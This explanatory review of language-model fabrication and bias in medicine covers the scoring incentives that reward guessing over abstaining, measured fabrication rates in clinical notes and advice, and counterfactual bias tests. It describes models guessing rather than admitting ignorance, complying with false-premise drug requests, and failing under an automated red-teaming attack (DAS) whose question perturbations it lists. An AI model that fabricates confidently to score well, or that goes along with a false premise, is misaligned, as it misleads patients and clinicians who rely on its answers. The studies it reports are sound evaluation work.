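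For such arbitrary facts, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once sets an approximate floor on the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where sr is the once-only share, *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with *N* allows for chance in which examples the training text happens to contain. At 100 million examples it subtracts only about 1.5 percentage points.

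The facts a model has seen help predict its errors because they indicate how much it has not seen. The supplement to the *Nature* paper relies on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample that occurs exactly once estimates the probability that the next draw will be something new. If many dosing facts appeared only once in the training data, many others probably never appeared.

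For a drug that treats an enzyme deficiency with a few hundred known patients, the starting dose for infants might appear in only one case report, and the dose for a still rarer variant might not appear in the training text at all. Apixaban's usual dose appears in many leaflets and guidelines, so, like the capital of France, it is easier for a model to learn. Body weight, drug class and available tablet sizes also rule out many doses, so a model can guess a dose better than a birthday, and the minimum error rate should be lower for doses. A wrong guess may be more dangerous, though, because a nearly plausible dose is easier to believe.

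The theorem applies only to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Doctors use chatbots that have gone through further training, often with search attached. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The *Nature* version adds that a well-trained chatbot should abstain and therefore no longer match its training text. The once-only floor explains the origin of many fabrications, but not why they persist after further training.

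### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

The third premise is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has probability *q* of being right, a guess earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever *q* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

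On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini got slightly more questions right, so a ranking by accuracy would have favored the model that fabricated more.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. The average score for answering is then

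*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about the infant dose for the enzyme deficiency:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
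| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The confidence threshold for answering can depend on how much harm a wrong answer could cause. A student revising for an exam may want the model's best guess at a drug's dose, but a doctor about to prescribe it needs a much higher threshold.

The *Nature* version uses the term "open rubrics" for questions that include their scoring rules, and tests the incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compared its two answers to each, and abstained if they disagreed. This safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The paper reports that open rubrics favor adopting it.

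Changing a test does not automatically change a model. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring shapes models indirectly, because developers choose data, designs and training methods by their effect on test scores. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies behave, which their theorems do not prove. Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM in *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that changing pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less might have other undesirable consequences.

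Direct evidence on training is recent and mixed. An earlier team put the threshold in the prompt and used the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty during training, but the model fabricated about equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced the failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method generates several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. The division erases the threshold's effect. If four of eight answers are right and four wrong, the right ones end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1, whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine.

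He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which would otherwise have dominated training. They then tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. New scoring can therefore change a model's behavior if the training method preserves the penalty. But 81% is below the 90% required at the highest threshold, and none of the eight tests was medical.

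Some benchmarks have also begun to account for abstention in their scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names two, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, but criticizes them for not checking whether the results hold across subgroups.

Researchers have not settled how much fabrication comes from missing knowledge and how much from the reward for answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure facts with questions that have no answer. The model probably can't retrieve a fact in either case, but the honest reply differs. Human raters may add to the pressure that grading puts on models to answer by rewarding a confident tone during preference training.

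### A default refusal and a familiar name

The incentive account assumes that a model has some internal signal of what it has learned, since otherwise it could not learn when to abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) dispute this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must always produce another token and has no internal state that marks missing knowledge. On their view, new incentives can change how often a model refuses, but only an external check can give it a basis for refusing at the right moment.

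Experiments on the inside of models contradict the strong form of this claim. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into separate features. They found features that indicate whether the model recognizes a name as one it can recall facts about. When they strengthened or weakened these features, the model refused to answer questions about people or things it knew, or invented facts about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found the features in a pretrained model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, so later training had apparently reused an existing signal.

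Anthropic, which develops Claude, described a related mechanism in 2025. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), the model Anthropic studied had a circuit that produced "I don't know" by default. A second signal, active for familiar names, switched that circuit off so that the model could answer. When a name was familiar but the model lacked the requested fact, this signal could still switch the circuit off, and the model would fabricate a plausible answer.

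*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (July 2026) supports part of this account in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. The researchers adjusted a familiarity signal inside the model. Pushing well-known names far enough toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals to 100%, and pushing unknown or invented names toward "familiar" cut refusals to zero. The researchers also found a separate refusal signal in later layers, which they could use to suppress refusals without changing familiarity. For unknown and invented names, the familiarity score didn't predict which ones the unaltered model would refuse, so familiarity doesn't fully explain when a model refuses on its own.

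These results rule out the claim that a model has no internal basis for abstaining. But Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a model can recognize a name without having the right fact about it, and a familiarity signal can't confirm that a dose is correct. Their solution is an external program that blocks any claim it can't validate against a structured database. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests, though it can only approve facts that someone has put in the database.

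If the same mechanism applies to drugs, asking a chatbot about an obscure drug may be safer than asking about a common one in an unusual setting. The chatbot may decline to give a dose for a drug whose name rarely appeared in its training text. If a doctor asks instead about apixaban in a child with a rare clotting disorder, the chatbot may invent a dose because the drug's name is familiar, even if the training text never gave a dose for such a patient. This is an inference, because the tests on Gemma used athletes' names, but it gives doctors a reason to check unusual doses of common drugs with particular care.

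## How often models fabricate medical content

Published fabrication rates for language models on medical tasks range from about 1% to more than 80%. The lowest figure comes from a study of consultation notes and is the share of sentences that the conversation did not support. The highest comes from a study that planted an invented detail in every question and counted how often the model elaborated on it. Much of the spread reflects differences in the task, in what researchers count as an error, and in whether the prompt is designed to mislead, but rates also depend on the model.

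The reported fabrication rate also depends heavily on whether it is counted per sentence or per note. If a note has 29 sentences, and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing something fabricated, the note has about a 35% chance of containing at least one such sentence. A vendor and a critic could therefore accurately report very different rates for the same notes.

### Notes and summaries

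In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 (June 2023 version, temperature zero) write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They varied the prompts and processing steps across 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

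| | Unsupported sentences in the notes | Relevant sentences left out of the notes |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of these errors) | 286 (17% of these errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The researchers called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They graded major errors on a five-step scale inspired by medical device certification, which combines the severity of the harm with the number of patients harmed. Suppose a note leaves out Mrs. Berger's ulcer, and another doctor restarts her apixaban too early. A severe bleed from which she soon recovers would be "considerable", the third step, and her death would be "major", the fourth. The fifth step, "catastrophic", requires harm to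 several patients.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely to cause harm than omissions, because a larger share of fabrications were major. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also makes the problem look small, because its denominator includes every sentence of the conversation, many of which a good note leaves out.

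Of the unsupported sentences, 43% were invented and 30% were negations, which contradict what someone said in the consultation. For example, a note might record that Mrs. Berger had no black stools when she had said she did, and the next clinician would have no reason to doubt it. Major fabrications were most common in the plan section, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

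Changing the instructions given to the same model made a large difference to the number of errors. One prompt led to four major fabrications and 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A revised prompt, which asked for important negative findings and let the model mark missing information as "unknown", reduced the counts to one fabrication and 10 omissions. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts first and write the note from that list, the counts rose to 25 fabrications and 47 omissions. The extraction step gives the model another chance to lose or distort something, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

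The researchers were testing prompts for their own product. They refined the prompts on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement, so the best prompts may do worse on new patients. They also report fewer errors per note than an earlier study found in notes written by people, which averaged one error and four omissions. That comparison is loose because different reviewers counted the errors in the earlier study.

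Other summarizing tests have produced much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies, gives fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, researchers had small models summarize reports on removing clots from brain arteries, and four of the models had fabrication rates of 23% to 25%. Nearly half of the fabrications gave the wrong side for the vessel, and almost a third named the wrong vessel as the one doctors had reopened. The reports repeat these details so often that they are easy to mix up, and a reader without the original report couldn't spot the error.

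Many studies do not count fabrications. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two reported a fabrication or error rate. In one, GPT-4 invented three scores on a short test of memory and thinking, while Meta's LLaMA-2 invented 27. The other found no fabrication in 60 answers to caregivers' questions, but a model that fabricates in nearly 5% of its answers would produce none in 60 answers about one time in twenty.

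### Medical questions and treatment advice

When a chatbot answers a question without a source document, reviewers have to compare the answer with medical knowledge in general. They usually count other errors as well as fabrications, so the rates are higher.

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in 2026 rated 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers to public health questions as problematic, and none of the chatbots supplied a complete reference list. The researchers used free versions from February 2025 and worded their prompts to strain the models, so the figure may not apply to newer models or ordinary questions. "Problematic" answers can also include misleading advice that contains no fabrication. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, who tested four chatbots on questions from patients seeking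 advice. Between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of answers were problematic, and between 5% (Claude) and 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) were unsafe.

Treatment decisions for individual patients are harder. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested six models on recommending emergency treatment for strokes caused by a blocked artery. Used on their own, the models averaged a fabrication rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. If Mrs. Berger had a stroke this week, advice that left out her recent bleed could kill her, because clot-dissolving drugs could reopen the ulcer.

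Extra medical training does not reliably prevent fabrication. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, compared general and medically tuned models on Med-HALT, a set of questions designed to provoke fabrication. Recent general models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted fabrication well from the start, while older models, including the medical ones, often did poorly. The comparison suggests that a hospital shouldn't choose a model for its medical label alone, though it doesn't show that medical training does harm, because the medical models were also older.

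Asking the recent models to reason step by step gave moderate but consistent improvements. In the note-writing experiments, however, the prompt that produced 25 major fabrications was of this type, so a technique that helps with exam-style questions may not help with documentation. Kim and colleagues also had physicians mark fabrications in answers about published hospital cases. In one answer, the model had added an irregular pulse to the emergency department findings. An irregular pulse is a typical sign of atrial fibrillation, so this small addition could eventually lead to a patient being prescribed an anticoagulant.

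Publicly available products also vary. OpenAI's GPT Store offers versions of ChatGPT that outside developers have customized with instructions and tools. In January 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood found 6,233 medical versions and tested 1,500, chosen to include popular and little-used ones (*Do No Harm?*, 2026). They gave each product one licensing-exam scenario five times and used software to score the answers. Between 25% and 30% of the products scored below 0.8 out of 1 for factual accuracy.

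That figure is the share of products with a low score, and the share of fabricated answers could be quite different. A single scenario also can't show how a product would do on other medical questions. In the audit, the number of conversations a product had hosted was almost unrelated to its accuracy score (correlation −0.03), and its reviews weren't a useful guide to accuracy either. Picking the most popular medical chatbot in the store therefore doesn't make a patient more likely to get an accurate one.

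### Invented references

References are easier to check than advice, because a paper either exists or does not. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and searched for all 115 references in them (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). Of those references, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but had wrong details, and 7% were real and accurate.

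Much newer models still invent references. In the rosacea comparison, the share of a model's references that were fabricated ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which readers may find unhelpful but which avoids fabricated references in those answers. The measure doesn't account for how many references a model gives, so a model that invents two of its four references has the same 50% rate as one that invents 20 of 40.

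### Planted details and false premises

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, 2025) reports the highest of these rates. The researchers wrote 300 short clinical cases, which physicians checked, and planted one fabricated detail in each. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". A model failed a case if it explained the invented detail or built on it instead of questioning it. The six models failed in 50% to 82% of cases.

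A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate reduced the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature made no difference, which fits the finding that low temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable but not more accurate. A warning may also lead a model to flag a real but rare test as possibly false.

These rates apply only to prompts that contain a false detail. If one in 200 clinical prompts contained such a detail, a 66% failure rate would affect about 0.3% of all prompts. But false details get into medical records by accident. A doctor may mistype a drug name, speech recognition software may transcribe one incorrectly, or an earlier AI-written note may contain a fabrication that the next model treats as a fact about the patient.

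How believable the false detail looks also matters. In a later study, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. The false claims came from social media, simulated cases and real discharge notes to which they had added one false recommendation. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, said that for these models "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

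heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models were more skeptical of claims from Reddit. Adding that many people supported a claim made the models almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept it, while attributing it to an experienced senior clinician made them more likely to. In ordinary use, it makes sense to trust a discharge note over a Reddit post. It also means that an error in Mrs. Berger's discharge note would be more likely to get through than the same error on a web forum.

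A false detail can also spread through a long conversation without appearing in the final answer. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), a test of medical models, withholds evidence from a case, delays it, or inserts a contradiction. One case, for example, contains negative hepatitis markers and an inserted statement that a hepatitis B test was positive. The test then tracks whether an unsupported claim appears, persists in later turns and ends up in the reasons for the diagnosis. These changes made the recent models it tested worse at noticing contradictions, revising a diagnosis and stopping unsupported claims from spreading. The final answer could still appear well supported, so a reviewer who read only that answer would have missed the problem.

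A request can also contain a false premise. *When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested five models with requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. In one, the user stated that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, though the two are the same drug. Some models complied with every such request, even though they had the knowledge to recognize the error.

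Missing knowledge can't explain these errors. The researchers attribute them to training that prioritizes helpfulness over honesty. Models complied less often when the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the relevant facts first. Further training on illogical requests also reduced compliance. Such errors could harm patients. Eliquis is a brand name for apixaban, so if a chatbot told a patient on Eliquis that it was unsafe and she should take apixaban instead, she might take both and double her dose.

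### Tests that adapt until the model fails

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated it for medicine with a method they call DAS, short for dynamic, automatic and systematic. They started with 100 licensing-exam questions from MedQA that each model had answered correctly. An attacking program then changed each question for up to five rounds, using the model's reply to select the next change.

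The program could change a question in six ways. It could replace the right option with "None of the options are correct", reverse the question so that it asked for the wrong treatment, or add more wrong options. It could also insert irrelevant details, misleading cues such as an authority's opinion, or a physically impossible measurement. By the end, the median model had switched to a wrong answer on 94% of the questions. Even o4-mini, the most resistant model, failed on 69%.

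The researchers repeated the attack on HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health cases with grading criteria written by physicians. The six models that did best on the unmodified cases failed 76% of the time on average, so the weakness isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

The 94% is the share of correct answers that became wrong, not a fabrication rate. It also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each round had a 40% chance of causing an error, five independent rounds would cause at least one in 92% of cases. Some answers might have changed without an attack, because models answer inconsistently and the researchers kept every question that a model got right on its first try. The result shows that a determined attacker can nearly always find a wording that makes a model fail. A patient who asks a question once will encounter such wordings far less often.

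DAS measured fabrication separately and without adapting the prompts. The models answered a fixed set of questions, and an automatic detector checked for seven types of failure, including invented guidelines, faulty reasoning and treatments that were unsafe for the patient. The average failure rate across the 15 models was above 74%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.47% for consultation notes, because the seven types cover much more than confabulation and the researchers had chosen the questions for a stress test.

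### What scoring rubrics miss

Developers increasingly grade open-ended medical answers with rubrics, which list what an answer should or should not contain. A second language model marks each item, and the marks add up to a score. Inserting a dangerous falsehood into an answer can leave its score unchanged. If a rubric for Mrs. Berger's case gives points for discussing bleeding risk, mentioning stroke risk and advising follow-up, an answer that does all three gets full marks whether it gives her apixaban dose as 5 mg or 50 mg.

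Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two similar collections, then used another model to insert one error into each answer. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, an invented study and a missed reason not to give a drug. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or management.

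The researchers then scored each original answer and its altered version separately and calculated the AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For pairs like these, it is the share in which the original scores higher, plus half the share of ties. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. If the original scored higher in 35% of pairs and tied in 50%, the AUROC would be 0.60.

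On HealthBench it was 0.599, and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, it was close to chance. Ties were the most common result in all three collections. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, so its rubrics are less likely to cover what an error affects. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed that these could change a patient's care.

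Rubrics worked best when they included the specific fact that the error had changed. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and fabricated answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts reduced the AUROC for difficult cases from 0.792 to 0.662 and increased ties from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list in advance every false statement that a model might add. For example, a criterion that checks the dose of apixaban won't detect an unnecessary second drug.

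Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught 91% of invented evidence, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after the grading model's training data ended. Checking each claim against a web search caught about 78% of the errors in a sample of pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those were real mistakes by o3.

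The blind spot affects training as well as testing. Some developers now use rubric scores as the reward when they train a model, so training doesn't penalize a fabrication that doesn't lower the score. This adds to the incentive to guess created by tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Have newer models improved?

Running an old test unchanged on new models would best show whether they fabricate less, but researchers seldom do this. The Med-HALT comparison tested older and newer models the same way, and the recent general models resisted fabrication better than their predecessors. However, all the models it compared date from early 2025 or before.

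In 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 fabricated 47% of the references in short papers it wrote on many medical topics. ChatGPT-5.2 still fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references when answering questions about a single skin disease. Because the tests were different, these figures can't be used to measure how much the rate has changed.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the note-writing or planted-detail tests on a model released this year. Current models may well do better on both, but the size of any improvement is unknown. The 1.47% figure often cited in discussions of AI-written notes comes from a test of a model from June 2023. A hospital that buys a documentation tool today would have to check a sample of its own notes against the recordings to know the tool's current fabrication rate.

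## Bias in medical answers

Counterfactual tests change one feature of a patient and compare a model's answers. In models from 2024, these tests found that demographic labels had large effects. In two tests published in 2026, the way a record described a patient affected the answers more than the patient's race did.

### Which differences are bias

Bias is a consistent difference in answers caused by a feature that should not affect the clinical decision. Ordinary variation between runs therefore does not count as bias. Deciding which features should not affect the decision is harder, because doctors often have good reason to treat patients differently.

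Pregnancy can be a valid medical reason for a chatbot to change its answer. ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood pressure drug, can harm a fetus, so a chatbot that suggests one to a woman with high blood pressure is right to switch to another drug when she says she is pregnant.

A patient's ancestry can legitimately change the probability of a diagnosis. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is much more common in people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa. Suppose one patient's chance of having it is 1% and another's is 0.01%, and a blood finding is 50 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the finding raises the first patient's chance to about 34% and the second's to about 0.5%, so a model should rate the disease as more likely in the first. Once a genetic test confirms the disease in both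 patients, ancestry no longer affects the diagnosis and is no reason to treat their pain differently. A race label is a crude guide to ancestry, since the disease also occurs in Mediterranean, Middle Eastern and Indian families.

Race is not a clinical reason to treat pain differently when the findings are identical. If a model recommends an opioid for a white patient but only acetaminophen for a Black patient with the same broken wrist, pain score and medical history, the difference has no clinical basis.

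The definition of bias covers only unjustified differences in a model's answers. If a model ignores pregnancy and recommends the same drug to a pregnant woman and to one who is not pregnant, when the drug is dangerous in pregnancy, it makes an error but is not biased in this sense. A fairness test that simply rewarded identical answers would encourage this error.

### How bias enters a model

Medical records reflect unequal care. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men had a 41% higher chance of under-triage than white women. A model that learns urgency from such records can learn the same under-triage. The effect can also be indirect. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an earlier kind of algorithm that used cost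 as a stand-in for medical need. If a group received less care, it cost less, so the algorithm rated its members as healthier.

Medical records also contain clinicians' opinions of their patients. Researchers at the University of Chicago searched nearly 40,000 clinicians' notes for seven negative words, such as "angry" and "noncompliant". According to HealthDay's *AI Reveals Negative Labels in Medical Records for Sickle Cell Patients* (2026), the words appeared in 15% of notes on sickle cell patients and 7% of notes on Black patients. A model can learn these descriptions in training, and they can also appear in the record of the patient it is asked about.

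If studies of a disease enrolled few women or few people from some communities, a model's training text will contain little about how the disease affects them, and its answers will tend to reflect the patients described most often in that text.

Other text links groups with diseases or traits more strongly than the facts justify. *Same child, different risk* cites a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked race-based medical claims. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared national statistics with the patients that three Chinese models invented for 8,289 teaching cases. The models did not reproduce the real social diversity of patients with these conditions.

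Preference training can add bias if the people who rate answers share a stereotype. It may also remove overt bias and leave subtler bias, because raters can easily spot an answer that openly disparages a racial group but are less likely to notice that a note's skeptical tone has led to the model recommending weaker pain relief. This would fit the recent results on stigmatizing language, though researchers have not isolated how much preference training contributes.

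### The counterfactual test

A full counterfactual test has five steps:

1. Write a case and choose the decision to compare, such as whether Mrs. Berger should restart apixaban today.
2. Make copies that differ in a single feature, and a control version that omits the feature.
3. Run every version many times, in separate sessions with the same settings.
4. Compare how often each version leads to the decision, and check that the difference exceeds the variation between runs of an unchanged version.
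5. Repeat this with many cases, and have clinicians judge whether the changed feature could justify the difference.

For a case *x*, the effect of changing "white" to "Black" is

*B*(*x*) = *P*(restart | *x*, Black) − *P*(restart | *x*, white).

In Mrs. Berger's case (50 of 100 runs against 70 of 100), *B* is −20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −33 to −7. With 5 of 10 runs against 7 of 10, the estimate is the same, but the interval is about −62 to +22, so the test can't establish even the direction of the difference.

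Averaging *B* over many cases can hide bias, because a model that gives Black patients too much care in some cases and too little in others may average zero. Testers can instead average the absolute size of the differences. Chance alone makes this average greater than zero, even for an unbiased model, so they have to compare it with the score from repeated runs of an unchanged case.

A swapped label may also carry clinical information. If a test changes "lives with her daughter" to "homeless", the patient may now have nowhere to recover and nobody to notice if she starts bleeding again, so a model that then keeps her in the hospital may be giving good advice. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing cases in which the feature should be irrelevant, but they will then learn less about cases in which it matters a little and the model gives it too much weight.

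### Race, income and other labels

The largest tests of demographic labels used models from 2024. The preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases, presenting each case with 23 demographic labels in turn and once with none. For each version, the models answered how urgent the case was, which tests to order, where to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

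The final study, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025, was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 variations and more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

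That multiple depends heavily on the comparison. In the preprint, one of the largest increases over the unlabeled control was 73%, for unhoused patients assessed by GPT-4o. The effects on urgency were much smaller, with an average rise of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points for the groups with a significant increase, such as Black and transgender patients.

Much of this bias consisted of recommending more care, which can also do harm. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and recommending a psychiatric assessment for a patient with a sprained ankle suggests that her identity is a sign of mental illness. Some models also recommended admission more often for unhoused patients, but this is harder to interpret because a doctor might do the same for a patient with no home to go to.

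*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in 136,000 answers from ten models about cases of digestive disease. The models' recommendations for mental health assessment differed substantially between groups. The odds of a recommendation were 1.63 times those of the control group for unhoused Black patients and 1.49 times for low-income patients. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of the control group, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they recommended one for 29% of unhoused Black patients.

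### Stigma in the record

In October 2026, Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern, a medical center in Dallas, published a test in *npj Digital Medicine* that used real patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they paired patients from two American emergency departments who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source models to predict which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated, so the researchers could tell whether a changed answer was also a worse one.

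With neutral clinical information, the models chose the right patient at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail, for 221,556 comparisons in total. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest rates, and results varied widely between models, but the frequent-visitor label worsened the choices in every model and in both hospitals' data.

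Stigmatizing wording caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes than neutral wording of the same kind of detail. However, some of the paired phrases differ in fact as well as tone. One pair is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and a doctor would want to know which was true. The test also measured harm to the patients who deteriorated, whereas a full assessment of whether a model should see the number of past visits would also count the cases in which that detail stopped it from overrating a patient who stayed well.

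In one study, race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful changes in the answers. Earlier, in 2024, Zack, Lehman and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that GPT-4 gave answers biased by race and gender when it diagnosed invented patients and planned their care. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other.

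In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote neutral cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases in each with wording that cast doubt on, blamed or maligned the patient. For example, "Still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Test results and vital signs stayed the same. Each version had 128 variants that differed in the patient's name, age, gender and, for three of the four conditions, race.

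The models chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the least care to 100 for the most. All nine models shifted toward less care. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a significant change, and the effect grew with the number of sentences. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Name, age, gender and race had far smaller effects.

If a clinician wrote in Mrs. Berger's record that she "claims" to have had no black stools, the same facts might therefore lead to different advice. But the score measures how much care a model recommends, not whether the care is right. The highest-scoring plan for sickle cell pain included four times as much hydromorphone, a strong opioid, as the next-highest plan, and a larger dose isn't always better. One of the wording pairs also changed a fact, from the patient "sometimes" needing more oxycodone than prescribed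 to "frequently" overusing it.

The researchers also had the models rate their attitudes to the patients on a questionnaire designed for clinicians. Stigmatizing wording lowered these ratings most for sickle cell disease, the condition for which it changed treatment least. Testers therefore can't use what a model writes about patients to judge how it will treat them.

### Typing errors, tone and gender

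Patients' own messages can have a similar effect. In a 2025 MIT study, *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages from a set of cancer cases and a Reddit health forum. They removed cases in which sex was medically relevant, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then recommended whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or get further resources.

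The table gives some of the results for advice on managing the problem at home, as average increases over the original messages:

| Change to the message | Changed recommendations | Recommendations for less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Uncertain language | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Gender removed | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 1.0% (not significant) |
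| Extra exclamation marks | 6.8% | 3.5% |
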